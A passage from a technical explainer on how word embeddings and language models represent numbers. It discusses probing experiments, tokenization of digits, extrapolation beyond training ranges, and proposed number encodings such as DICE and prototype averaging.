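The same kind of vectors did much worse in the similarity tests by Naik and colleagues, where only 18 percent of numbers had the right nearest neighbour in the best GloVe set. An important reason for the difference is that regression can use a single direction that tracks a number's value, while cosine similarity depends on all directions. Wallace and colleagues point out that their neural probes can also pick up highly non-linear patterns, but that can't be the main reason, because linear regression already explains 99 percent of the variance.

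A made-up example with three coordinates shows how much the two methods can differ. The first coordinate holds the number's size, scaled to run from −1 to 1. The other two record whether the number ends in 0, and they vary more than the first.

| Number | Size | Ends in 0 | Doesn't end in 0 | Cosine with 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −0.860 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 71 | −0.858 | 0 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 80 | −0.840 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
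| 999 | 0.998 | 0 | 2 | −0.18 |

By cosine similarity, the vector for 70 is almost identical to the vector for 80 but not very similar to the vector for 71. The vectors pass the broad test because 71 is still more similar to 70 than 999 is. They fail the strict and one-vs-all tests because 80 is more similar to 70 than 71 is. Yet the formula $500 + 500 \times \text{size}$ recovers all four numbers exactly. A regression trained on enough vectors of this kind would learn this formula, because the other two coordinates don't help predict the value and would get weights near zero.

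Averaging the nearest neighbours also works fairly well in this example. The vectors closest to that of 70 belong to 60 and 80, and those two numbers average 70. This fits the intermediate results Naik and colleagues got from nearest-neighbour regression, although they used a different set of numbers.

Real word vectors contain something like the round-number coordinates. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put the vectors of integers in numerical order and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the coordinates repeat at each interval. The repetition peaked at intervals of 2, 5 and 10 in GloVe, fastText and every language model they examined. Part of the vector for 70 therefore resembles those for 60 and 80 more than the one for 71. Cosine similarity counts this repeating part in full, along with any other differences in how people use the two numbers, but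 regression can ignore the repeating part.

Regression can separate a property from other variation in the vectors only when the two lie in different directions. Fu and colleagues describe a case where the directions overlap. They trained several language models on the same text and used linear probes to predict a number's last digit, which is its remainder when divided by 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on the vectors of a Transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and most current language models. It scored at chance on the vectors of an LSTM, even though these had a stronger pattern repeating every ten numbers. Numbers with the same last digit varied so much along the directions of this pattern that the groups for different digits overlapped. The small regression error for GloVe shows that other variation does not obscure size in this way in its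 vectors.

DICE is the opposite extreme because its vectors contain only size. They passed 95.6 percent of the one-vs-all tests for magnitude, so here cosine similarity and a trained probe agree. The score also suggests that equally distant neighbours need not make a good set of vectors fail many of these tests, although the test's definition might suggest that they would.

### Number words in four languages

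Wallace and colleagues also decoded English number words, but only those below 100, to avoid names made of several words. Johnson, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models*, used number words from 0 to 999 in Danish, English, French and Japanese. They tested multilingual versions of BERT, DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) and the larger XLM. They kept these encoders fixed and used a network with one hidden layer as the probe.

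In one task, the probe had to distinguish valid numbers, such as "five hundred", from invalid ones, such as "two hundred three and fifty". In the other, it had to decide which of two numbers is larger. Each task had two versions, one with the number words alone and one with the words placed in one of eleven sentence templates, such as "There are seven hundred books in the library". In the comparison task, both numbers went into the same template. Each dataset had 30,000 examples for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing.

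Validity was fairly easy to detect. With the words alone, accuracy ranged from 64 percent for BERT in French to 100 percent for DistilBERT in English. In sentences it ranged from 56 to 86 percent. This is modest evidence about numeracy, because a probe can often spot an invalid phrase from the order of its words without knowing what they are worth. Comparison was much harder (accuracy in percent, with 50 as chance):

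| Input | Model | Danish | English | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | BERT | 52 | 56 | 54 | 63 |
| | DistilBERT | 64 | 74 | 70 | 61 |
| | XLM | 59 | 77 | 69 | 73 |
| In sentences | BERT | 52 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| | DistilBERT | 52 | 56 | 56 | 51 |
| | XLM | 57 | 63 | 54 | 54 |

These scores are weaker than they look. For two random numbers below 1,000, a probe that used only whether each English phrase contains "hundred" would be right about 59 percent of the time. A probe that also used the hundreds digit would reach about 95 percent, since two random numbers share that digit only one time in ten. The best result in the table, 77 percent, is well short of that. The probe also had ample training data. With 30,000 training pairs and only 1,000 numbers, each number appeared about 60 times on average, whereas Wallace and colleagues always tested on numbers the probe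 had never seen.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that larger models do better, but their results don't support this very well. DistilBERT beat XLM, which has about four times as many parameters, on validity in all four languages when the words stood alone. The languages also didn't rank as the researchers had expected. They had predicted that Japanese would be easiest, because its number words are so regular (thirty is written "three ten"), and that French would be hardest, because it counts partly in twenties.

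These encoders may hold more information about the size of number words than this probe could detect. Johnson and colleagues used standard classifiers that, by default, pass the probe a single vector summarising the whole input, so the probe can succeed only if that vector already reflects how the two numbers compare, or at least keeps their values separate. In the list-maximum task, by contrast, the LSTM received a separate vector for every number and learned to compare them itself. When Johnson and colleagues also trained the encoders' weights, accuracy rose above 99 percent on both tasks in every language except Danish, where it reached 95 percent on sentences. The encoders can evidently learn to put the comparison into the summary vector, but little in their original training rewarded this.

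## Why did character-level models do better than BERT?

A number's value is the sum of its digits, each multiplied by the power of ten for its place. For numbers of up to four digits, with zeros filling any empty places,

$$v = 1000\,d_3 + 100\,d_2 + 10\,d_1 + d_0$$

where $d_3$ is the thousands digit and $d_0$ the units digit. Suppose a vector has ten coordinates for each place, with a 1 for the digit that stands there and a 0 for the other nine. A linear probe can then recover every value exactly. It gives "8 in the hundreds place" a weight of 800, "4 in the tens place" a weight of 40, and so on. There are only 40 of these weights, and among 8,000 training numbers between 0 and 9,999, each digit appears in each place about 800 times. GloVe, which ignores spelling, has no such shortcut.

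### Filters and padding

ELMo's wider filters can distinguish digits by position, even though its vectors don't have labelled places. ELMo keeps only each filter's strongest response and discards where it occurred, so a filter one character wide gives the same result for 1847 and 7481. A filter four to seven characters wide covers the whole number at once and can weight each position differently, so it can give different results for the two numbers.

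A string has to be at least as long as the filter, so software fills out short strings with a padding symbol, usually on the right. Wallace and colleagues found that this makes numbers harder to learn. With five slots and dots for padding, 11 and 110 look like this:

| Number | Padded on the right | Padded on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 1 · · · | · · · 1 1 |
| 110 | 1 1 0 · · | · · 1 1 0 |

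With padding on the right, the tens digit of 11 and the hundreds digit of 110 occupy the same slot, so no single weight for that slot works for both numbers. With padding on the left, the units digit always comes last, so one filter with the weights 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 could compute the value. Wallace and colleagues report that left padding substantially reduced errors on new numbers and sped up training, though they give no figures for the difference. Padding on both sides also helped.

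### Spelling without training

One character-level model was a CNN with left padding, a small network with sliding filters like ELMo's. Another was an LSTM, which takes in one character at a time. Both networks were trained on the number tasks together with the probe, so their vectors were not frozen. Their scores indicate how much a network can learn from spelling when trained for that purpose, but they are not evidence of what a model learns from text.

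For comparison, Wallace and colleagues froze both networks at their random starting weights and trained only the probe. They also tested the character CNN from the question-answering model NAQANet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for picking the largest of five numbers, and the RMSE for decoding:

| Vectors | Largest of five: 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9999 | Decoding: 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9999 |
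|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 90 | 78 | 72 | 2.23 | 13.77 | 174.21 |
| BERT | 95 | 62 | 52 | 3.21 | 29.00 | 431.78 |
| ELMo | 98 | 88 | 76 | 2.35 | 13.48 | 62.20 |
| Untrained character LSTM | 70 | 66 | 55 | 7.61 | 46.50 | 210.34 |
| Untrained character CNN | 97 | 87 | 84 | 2.64 | 9.67 | 44.40 |
| NAQANet's character CNN | 88 | 90 | 82 | 2.87 | 5.34 | 35.39 |
| Trained character LSTM | 98 | 92 | 76 | 2.55 | 8.65 | 18.33 |
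| Trained character CNN | 97 | 93 | 88 | 2.50 | 4.92 | 11.57 |

ELMo's advantage over GloVe is clearest in decoding on the largest range, where its error is about a third of GloVe's. On the middle range, the two decode about equally well. BERT is last among the pre-trained models on both of the larger ranges, though an error of 432 on a range of 10,000 still corresponds to an R² of about 0.98. Its vectors encode a number's value approximately but not precisely. Picking the largest of five numbers requires that precision on the largest range, because the numbers in a list mostly share their first two digits.

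Surprisingly, the untrained CNN beat ELMo at both tasks on the largest range, even though its filters were random and it had never processed any text. Each random filter that covers a whole number computes a weighted sum of the number's digits, with a different arbitrary weight for each place. One such sum is useless, but a probe that receives many of them can combine them into something close to the number's value, which is the sum with weights 1000, 100, 10 and 1. Wallace and colleagues compare this to earlier work on images, where networks with random filters also produced useful features.

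ELMo's scores on digits are therefore poor evidence that it learned the values of numbers from text, since its access to their spelling could explain the scores. ELMo had a lower error than the untrained network when adding numbers up to 9,999 (45.71 against 69.14), but both figures varied by about 20 from one shuffle to the next. Part of the untrained network's lead may come from left padding, which Wallace and colleagues chose with numbers in mind.

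But access to the spelling isn't enough. The untrained LSTM also received every digit, and it did worse than GloVe on all the tasks. With random weights, the LSTM probably loses information about the early digits as it reads the later ones, and the early digits contribute most to a number's value.

The results also help explain NAQANet's success at comparing numbers. Its full vectors, which include GloVe's, scored 72 percent at picking the largest of five numbers from the widest range, the same as GloVe alone. Without the GloVe part, they scored 82 percent, so most of the information NAQANet could use to compare large numbers probably came from their spelling.

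### How BERT splits a number

BERT also starts from the written form, but splits it into pieces of varying length. Its method, WordPiece, takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the beginning of the word, then does the same with the remainder, as Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* explains. *BERT Meets Chinese Word Segmentation* (2019) reports that a Chinese version of BERT keeps 2004 whole but splits 2424 into 24, 2 and 4, so the digits 24 appear once as a single piece and once as two.

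BERT can start from entirely different vectors for adjacent numbers. According to *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings*, a blog post about an English version of BERT, the vocabulary contains every one- and two-digit number, but only 258 three-digit and 304 four-digit ones. Most of the four-digit entries are years from the past five centuries, and the rest are mainly round numbers such as 5000. BERT therefore has a single vector for 5000, which contains no more information about its digits than a GloVe vector would, but it has to assemble 5001 from pieces, probably 500 and 1. Wallace and colleagues suspected that such differences were why BERT did badly.

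BERT's scores mostly fit the suspicion that it handles numbers worse when they are split into pieces. The version tested was lower-cased, and its vocabulary may differ slightly from the one in the blog post. Between 0 and 99, where each number is a single piece, BERT picked the largest of five numbers 95 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for GloVe. It fell behind GloVe once most of the numbers had to be split. The addition results fit less well, because even between 0 and 99 BERT's error was 4.56 and GloVe's was 0.80.

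ELMo and BERT also differ in their architecture, training text and training task, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of word pieces. Changing how one model splits numbers is a better test. Thawani and colleagues report gains from splitting BERT's numbers into single digits, as the question-answering model GenBERT does, and from retraining BERT with numbers in scientific notation. GenBERT was also trained in arithmetic, which must account for some of its improvement.

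### Decimals and number words

For decimals, half of the lists repeated one integer with different digits after the point, such as 15.3, 15.6 and 15.1, so that the integer part alone could not decide the answer. Between 0.0 and 99.9, ELMo picked the largest of five 91 percent of the time and BERT 82 percent. Between 0.0 and 999.9, ELMo scored 59 percent, BERT 51 and the trained character CNN 75. Wallace and colleagues attribute BERT's difficulty with decimals to its word pieces, but ELMo's accuracy fell by 32 points on the larger range and BERT's by 31. The gap between the two was also much smaller than the 24 points for whole numbers up to 9,999. Both models did well on negative numbers, with ELMo scoring 96 percent and BERT 94 on numbers between −50 and 50.

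Number words reversed the order. These are the results for the words from "zero" to "ninety-nine":

| Vectors | Largest of five (%) | Decoding error |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 91 | 3.94 |
| GloVe | 90 | 4.75 |
| ELMo | 82 | 7.31 |
| BERT | 66 | 13.55 |
| Trained character CNN | 99 | 7.85 |

ELMo's 82 percent varied by 10 points across shuffles, so that gap could be luck. On the words up to "fifty", though, ELMo scored 75 percent and GloVe 93, with less variation. Letters have no place value, so a filter that adds up weighted characters gains nothing from the spelling of "seventy-five". The word is also twelve characters long, which is more than any of ELMo's filters can cover. word2vec and GloVe have a separate vector for each of these words. The characters stopped helping ELMo when numbers were written as words instead of digits, which is good evidence that the help had come from place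 value.

The same table fits poorly with the usual explanation of BERT's weakness. BERT's standard tokenizer, the program that splits its text, divides "seventy-five" at the hyphen, so these words should break up in a regular and meaningful way. BERT still came last by a wide margin. Its difficulty may come more from having a number spread over several vectors than from where the splits fall. Wallace and colleagues don't say how they obtained one vector from several pieces. If they kept the vector of a single piece, the probe relied on BERT's layers having copied the rest of the number into that vector, and BERT's training may have done little to encourage this.

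### Writing the same number in seven ways

*Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) describes a more controlled experiment on how spelling affects arithmetic. The researchers kept the model the same and changed only how they wrote the numbers. They used T5, which takes in one text and generates another, and normally splits numbers about as irregularly as BERT does. They trained all of T5's weights on 1,000 questions like "What is 52 plus 148?" and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

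| How they wrote 832 | Accuracy at addition |
|---|---|
| 832 | Poor with two digits, zero from five digits on |
| 8 3 2 | Much higher, but zero by 15 digits |
| 8_3_2 | Much higher, but zero by 15 digits |
| 0 8 3 2 | About 20% at 15 digits |
| eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, failure from 20 |
| 8 100 3 10 2 | Near 100% up to 15 digits |
| 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Near 100% up to 15 digits |

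Putting spaces between the digits removes the irregular pieces, and the large improvement shows how much those pieces had hurt. But T5 still has to count the digits to the right of an 8 to distinguish 800 from 8 million, and Nogueira and colleagues think this becomes too hard as numbers grow. Adding zeros at the front, which is left padding again, helped with the longer numbers. The last two forms write the place value next to each digit, so T5 doesn't have to count. With the most compact version, T5 learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits.

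These differences largely reflect how much training data the model needs. With enough examples, every way of writing the numbers, including ordinary digits, reached at least 97 percent accuracy. Word pieces evidently made addition slow to learn but not impossible, and the same may be true of BERT's number vectors. BERT trained on ordinary text, where exact values seldom matter for predicting a missing word.

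### Single digits or groups of three

Most large language models no longer split numbers into irregular pieces. Some, including Qwen, the early Llama models and Gemma 3, treat each digit as a separate unit, or token. Others, including Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the same grouping of up to three digits in a reverse-engineered version of Claude's tokenizer.

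Splitting numbers into groups of three digits can bring back the problem of right padding. GPT-5 groups digits from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The token 123 stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites work by Singh and Strouse, who found that grouping from the right, which splits 1234 into 1 and 234, made GPT-style models more accurate at arithmetic.

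In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of these groups in the errors of models released by 2025. They asked each model to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which left no short group over. Many wrong answers began like the sum of the two numbers with one of them shifted sideways. The shift was usually three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which use groups of three, and one place for Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which use single digits.

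Single digits are not necessarily the better choice, because the single-digit models tended to make more of these alignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce such errors when the digits are grouped regularly. A 60-digit number is 60 single-digit tokens or 20 three-digit tokens, so a single-digit model has more tokens to count, as T5 did. It also has to combine the digits into a value. *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?* (2024) cites a 10 percent drop in performance for a digit-level version of Google's FLAN when the same question expressed its number in thousands.

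Tokens can also be too long. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. When the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, the number vectors developed the same patterns as in large language models, repeating every 2, 5 and 10. When most six-digit numbers were single tokens, the vectors did not. With so many separate tokens, each one presumably appears too rarely in training, and nothing in its form connects it to the tokens for nearby numbers.

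The 2019 probes tested numbers only as input. A model that generates text also has to produce numbers in the same units it reads, and Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that the output units matter more. A model with single-digit tokens can work out 578 one digit at a time, but a model with a token for 578 must choose all three digits at once. Baeumel and colleagues trained small models on three-digit addition and varied the input and output units separately. Models with the same kind of output learned at a similar pace whatever the input, and those that produced single digits learned more reliably.

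The accuracy figures are less one-sided. Among the best training runs, models with single digits in both the input and output got every answer right, and models with whole numbers in both got 85 percent. Both mixed versions reached about 99 percent, so single digits in the input alone recovered nearly all of the loss. Baeumel and colleagues make a stronger case about training than about what the best models can achieve. They also found that only 11 of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning mention how the models they test split numbers, while 83 compare models that split them differently without saying so.

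Developers must choose a tokenizer before they train a model. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) finds that changes to tokenization or architecture that help new models often can't be applied to finished ones. One proposal for new models returns to one vector per number, as in GloVe, but computes the vector from the number's value. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) does this with BitTokens, which encode a number by its binary digits, so that each bit has a fixed place in the vector. Tests so far cover only small language models. A full-size model would also need a reliable way to find the numbers in its text and to choose how many digits to write.

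## Why did the probes fail on numbers outside their training range?

The first sign that numbers outside the training range cause trouble also came from NAQANet, the question-answering model that led Wallace and colleagues to study word vectors. Its developers trained it on DROP, a collection of passages with questions that often require counting, adding or comparing numbers. One passage describes an American football game with field goals of 33, 21, 53 and 24 yards, and a question asks for the longest. NAQANet correctly answered 53, although its training data contained only passages, questions and answers, with no separate information about which numbers are larger.

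Many DROP questions can be answered without knowing how large the numbers are. NAQANet can copy an answer from the passage or the question, pick a count from 0 to 9, or multiply each number in the passage by −1, 0 or 1 and add up the results. To find how many years lie between 1997 and 2003, it multiplies 2003 by 1 and 1997 by −1, and it can choose the signs from the surrounding words. Wallace and colleagues therefore looked at questions that use comparisons or superlatives, such as "longest" or "shortest".

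NAQANet had an F1 score of 49 on all questions and 89 on either-or comparisons. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. On other comparisons, such as which player had a touchdown longer than 20 yards, NAQANet scored 49.8. It scored 67.7 on superlatives, which is better evidence that it uses the sizes of numbers because superlatives are harder to guess than either-or questions.

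### Larger numbers in the passages

Wallace and colleagues then added the same random integer to every number in a passage, or multiplied every number by it. Both changes keep the numbers in the same order, so the longest field goal is still the longest. To keep the original answers valid, they changed only the vectors NAQANet received for the numbers, not the text. In two other tests, they replaced digits with number words.

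| Change to the passage | F1, all questions | F1, superlatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 67.7 |
| Add 1 to 20 | 47.7 | 64.1 |
| Add 21 to 100 | 41.4 | 40.4 |
| Multiply by 2 to 10 | 41.1 | 39.3 |
| Multiply by 11 to 100 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| Write 0 to 20 as words | 45.5 | 63.8 |
| Write 21 to 100 as words | 41.9 | 46.1 |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that NAQANet handles numbers well inside its training range but can fail outside it. Missing vocabulary might explain some of the drop in performance when the numbers in a passage are multiplied. For example, a 53-yard field goal multiplied by 60 becomes 3,180 yards, and GloVe may have no vector for 3180. But missing vocabulary can't explain much of the drop when a number between 21 and 100 is added, because most football distances then become common numbers below 200.

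The last row complicates their conclusion. Writing 75 as "seventy-five" doesn't change its value, yet the superlative score fell by more than 21 points. Number words in DROP usually stand for small numbers, so "seventy-five" was probably rare in training. An unfamiliar vector can evidently hurt NAQANet even when the value is familiar. The tests with larger numbers change both the vector and the value, so they don't separate the two effects.

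### Probes just beyond the range

Wallace and colleagues repeated the probing tasks with test numbers outside the training range to see whether the problem was specific to NAQANet. For decoding, they trained the probes on 80 percent of the integers from −500 to 500 and tested them on numbers as far out as −2,000 and 2,000. The probes were accurate inside the training range but failed outside it. With word2vec, the predicted value fell almost steadily as the true number rose. With BERT, predictions usually stayed near the highest training value.

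The plots of these results don't include error figures, but the error from a plateau is easy to calculate. A probe that predicts 500 for every number from 501 to 2,000 has an RMSE of about 866 and an R² of −3. Predicting 1,250 every time would be much more accurate.

Decoding requires the probe to produce values larger than any it was trained to produce. Picking the largest of five numbers does not, because the answer is only a position in the list. Wallace and colleagues trained this probe on numbers from 0 to 150 and tested it on three ranges just above. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 20 as chance:

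| Vectors | 151–160 | 151–180 | 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17 | 22 | 15 |
| word2vec | 14 | 16 | 11 |
| GloVe | 19 | 17 | 21 |
| BERT | 35 | 11 | 14 |
| ELMo | 65 | 57 | 38 |
| NAQANet, full vectors | 31 | 29 | 25 |
| NAQANet, character CNN only | 58 | 53 | 48 |
| Untrained character CNN | 80 | 47 | 41 |
| Trained character CNN | 81 | 75 | 73 |
| Trained character LSTM | 88 | 84 | 82 |

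GloVe and word2vec both scored 90 percent when the test numbers lay between 0 and 99 and the training numbers surrounded them. Above the training range, they did no better than random vectors, even on the first ten numbers. Difficulty producing large outputs therefore does not fully explain the failure.

The two NAQANet rows suggest that GloVe can lower accuracy. Removing the GloVe part of the vectors raised accuracy on the nearest range from 31 to 58 percent, probably because the probe had learned to rely on GloVe coordinates that tracked size only up to 150.

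### Networks also fail on plain numbers

One possible cause is the probe itself rather than the word vectors. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks, each with three hidden layers of eight units, to copy a number from input to output. They trained 100 networks for each of several activation functions (the function a unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs), using numbers from −5 to 5, and tested them on numbers from −20 to 20. The average error rose steeply outside the training range. It was worst for strongly curved functions such as the sigmoid, and milder for functions that training can make nearly straight.

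Standard networks also failed to extrapolate in arithmetic. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 matches an untrained network, the best standard feedforward network scored 0.2 on sums inside the training range and 42.6 outside it. An LSTM that received its inputs one at a time scored 0.0 inside the range and 96.1 outside it. A purely linear model scored 0.0 in both cases, so the data were sufficient to learn a rule that extrapolates, but the standard networks did not learn one.

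*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) helps explain this failure. It studied networks with ReLU activations, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Wallace and colleagues used the same activations in their decoding and addition networks. Xu and colleagues found that, outside the training data, the predictions of a ReLU network almost immediately become linear along any direction from the origin. They proved this for two-layer networks, assuming infinite width and infinitely small training steps, and confirmed it experimentally in ordinary networks.

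A curved relationship therefore goes wrong beyond the training range, even if the network has learned it perfectly up to that point. Take a probe that receives a number's base-10 logarithm and has to return the number, as in one of the baselines that Wallace and colleagues used. Suppose it is exactly right up to 1,000, where the logarithm is 3, and then continues in a straight line at the same slope. For 10,000, where the logarithm is 4, it would predict

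$$1000 + 1000 \ln 10 \approx 3303$$

Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network trained on enough data learns a linear function everywhere, including outside the training range, if the data cover every direction from the origin. In experiments, errors outside that range were much larger when one input coordinate never varied in training or when some coordinates took values of only one sign.

This theorem implies that a ReLU network should learn to copy numbers, since the target is linear and training numbers from −5 to 5 cover both directions. Trask and colleagues nevertheless found errors with every non-linear function they tried. The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes infinitely wide networks, while theirs had eight units per layer. Together, the results suggest that failure on plain numbers depends on the network and its training, and that better design could avoid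 it.

Trask and colleagues proposed such a design, a layer called the neural accumulator. Training pushes its weights towards −1, 0 or 1, so it mostly adds and subtracts its inputs without rescaling them. A larger version, the NALU, can also multiply and divide by working with logarithms, and it learns which operation to use. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) describes the NALU as the first of a new class of modules. Both versions had an error score of 0.0 on sums outside the training range. The NALU was less reliable at division, where one of its error scores was more than nine times that of an untrained network.

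The accumulator also worked when the inputs were images rather than numbers. In one task, a network had to count how often each digit appeared in a series of ten images of handwritten digits. On series of 1,000 images, a standard LSTM was off by 198.5 on average, and a network with the accumulator was off by 3.32. That network trained its image-reading part together with the accumulator, so it could learn features that suited addition, whereas a probe on GloVe cannot change the vectors.

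### No rule from one number to the next

The list-maximum results also show that the probe's design can't fully explain the failures. The same kind of LSTM probe picked the largest of five numbers between 151 and 200 with 82 percent accuracy from trained character vectors and 21 percent from GloVe vectors. The character network had an advantage because it trained together with the probe, but the untrained character CNN, whose vectors were frozen like GloVe's, still reached 80 percent on the range nearest the training numbers.

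For a held-out number inside the training range, the probe can interpolate between smaller and larger training numbers, but above the range it has to extrapolate from smaller numbers alone. The probe has learned which features of the GloVe vectors rise with size from 0 to 150. Nothing in GloVe's training makes those features keep rising above 150, and no formula produces the vector for 151 from the vector for 150.

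The condition Xu and colleagues identified is also unlikely to hold for these vectors. GloVe vectors have 300 coordinates, and the decoding probe had about 800 training numbers. If the vector for 1,500 differs from those of the training numbers in a direction that hardly varied among them, the training data do little to determine the probe's prediction for 1,500.

Character-based vectors have something closer to a rule, because numbers share digits. However, their success just above 150 is less impressive than it looks, because the networks needed only to recombine familiar digits, which is easier than handling new ones. When padding on the left lines up the places, 187 shares its hundreds digit with 120, its tens digit with 83 and its units digit with 47, all of which are in the training range. The same is true of every number from 151 to 199. The first exception is 200, because no training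 number has a 2 in the hundreds place.

The decoding test up to 2,000 does contain digits in places where a probe trained up to 500 never sees them: 6, 7, 8 or 9 in the hundreds place, and any digit in the thousands place. Given 842, a linear probe with a separate weight for each digit in each place can have learned to add 40 for the 4 and 2 for the 2, but it has no training example from which to learn to add 800 for the 8. It would have to infer that each step in the hundreds place adds another 100, and separate weights don't encourage that. Wallace and colleagues' trained character networks failed on this larger range too.

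### Years

A third possible cause is that some numerals mostly stand for years. Jiang, Nian and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence in *Learning Numeral Embedding*. They trained vectors for a set of typical numbers on a billion-word Wikipedia corpus and listed the ordinary words closest to each.

| Number | Among its closest words |
|---|---|
| 10 | ten, six, eleven, pm, seconds |
| About 1,599 | johann, renaissance, baroque, shakespeare |
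| About 2,000 | millennium, decade, internet, twentieth |
| About 10,372 | thousand, approximately, roughly |
| About 8.2 million | million, total, budget, dollars |

The words near 1,599 and 2,000 describe periods, while those near 1,600 and 2,001 describe amounts. The vector for 1,600 would therefore contain quite different information from the vectors used to train a probe on numbers up to 500.

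Vectors for years may still encode the numbers' values. GloVe's decoding error was less than 2 percent of the range from 0 to 9,999, which contains every year of the last two millennia. When the training numbers include years, the probe can apparently use words associated with a historical period to estimate size, because numbers like 1590 and 1610 appear near similar words.

The use of numbers as years also can't explain why the GloVe probes fail between 151 and 200, since writers rarely use those numbers for years. It may well contribute to the failure between 1,000 and 2,000, but Wallace and colleagues didn't test that range separately. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving a numeral like 2019 two vectors, one as a year and one as an ordinary quantity, but leave this to future work.

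### Adding larger numbers to the training data

The simplest fix is to train on larger numbers. Wallace and colleagues copied the passage for every comparison and superlative question in DROP's training data, multiplied the numbers in the copy by a random integer from 1 to 10, and then added a random integer from 0 to 20. They trained NAQANet on both the original and altered passages. For a harder test, they multiplied the numbers in the validation passages by an integer from 11 to 20 and added an integer from 21 to 40.

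On that test, the altered passages doubled NAQANet's F1 score on superlative questions. They also helped slightly on the original passages, raising F1 on comparisons from 76.4 to 77.7.

The test uses larger multipliers than training, but the resulting numbers overlap a good deal. A 5-yard run becomes a number between 76 and 140 in the test, while a 45-yard pass can become anything from 45 to 470 in training. Wallace and colleagues describe the method as turning extrapolation into interpolation. The method works well when developers can predict which numbers a system will need, but it doesn't teach the system a rule for numbers beyond those.

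### Averaging typical numbers

Jiang and colleagues started from the vocabulary problem. Most numbers are too rare to get a good vector of their own, so they chose a few hundred typical numbers, or prototypes, and trained vectors only for those. Any other number $n$ gets a weighted average:

$$e(n) = \sum_{p} w_p(n)\, e(p), \qquad w_p(n) \propto \frac{1}{|f(p) - f(n)|}$$

Here $e(p)$ is the vector of prototype $p$, the weights $w_p(n)$ add up to 1, and $f(x) = \ln x + 1$ for numbers above 1. Prototypes closer to $n$ on this compressed scale get larger weights. If 10 and 100 were the only prototypes, the vector for 30 would be 52 percent of the vector for 10 and 48 percent of the vector for 100. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version in which the weights come from a mixture of bell curves along the number line.

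They trained the prototypes with skip-gram and compared them with ordinary skip-gram, which gives each frequent numeral its own vector. On the 2,342 most frequent numerals, the averaging method ranked the right nearest neighbour first 68 percent of the time, against 12 percent for ordinary skip-gram. With a two-layer probe, the decoding error fell from 1,035 to 183, and the bell-curve version reduced it to 68. For all of these probes, they randomly assigned 80 percent of the numerals to training and 20 percent to testing, so most test numbers fell within the training range.

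The method also helps with numbers that are missing from the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues tested a network that labelled heights, weights and sizes in messages from customers of an online clothes shop. They then changed the numbers slightly, for instance from 177 to 176 or 178. When the network had been trained on a tenth of the data, this change lowered its F1 from 75.8 to 71.7 with ordinary skip-gram vectors, and from 78.5 to 76.9 with the bell-curve version. The new numbers were still plausible heights and weights, so the test shows an advantage on unseen numbers inside a familiar range.

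The method interpolates between prototypes and has no rule for numbers beyond the largest one, where the formula breaks down. In the example with two prototypes, 1,000,000 is 1.25 times as far from 10 as from 100 on the compressed scale. The same is true of 36, so the two numbers get practically the same vector. With hundreds of prototypes, two numbers are unlikely to match this closely, but the weights for very large numbers still become more even, and their vectors approach a plain average. This may seldom matter in practice, because the prototypes from Wikipedia run into the trillions.

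### Turning values into angles

DICE, the method of Sundararaman and colleagues that turns each number into an angle between 0 and 180 degrees, does have an exact rule, but only inside a range that the user chooses beforehand. With a range from 0 to 10,000, the number 2,500 gets an angle of 45 degrees. In the two-coordinate version, its vector is the cosine and sine of that angle, (0.71, 0.71). The vector for 5,000 is (0, 1) and the vector for 10,000 is (−1, 0). A longer version, which Sundararaman and colleagues used in their experiments, had these scores on the three probing tasks:

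| Task | 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding (RMSE) | 0.43 | 0.83 | 3.16 |
| Addition (RMSE) | 0.75 | 2.79 | 29.95 |
| Largest of five (%) | 98 | 87 | 96 |

The decoding errors are lower than those for any of the vectors that Wallace and colleagues tested. For addition on the largest range, however, the trained character CNN had a lower error, 15.09.

The test numbers were a random fifth of each range, so none of these scores measures extrapolation. DICE could hardly have passed an extrapolation test, because it gives every number outside the chosen range a random angle. The vector for 15,000 could be the same as the one for 2,500. Extending the scale past 10,000 wouldn't help for long, because 20,000 would get 360 degrees and have the same vector as 0. Sundararaman and colleagues chose ranges that left out only about 2 percent of the numbers in their texts, and they name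 unseen numbers as a topic for future work.

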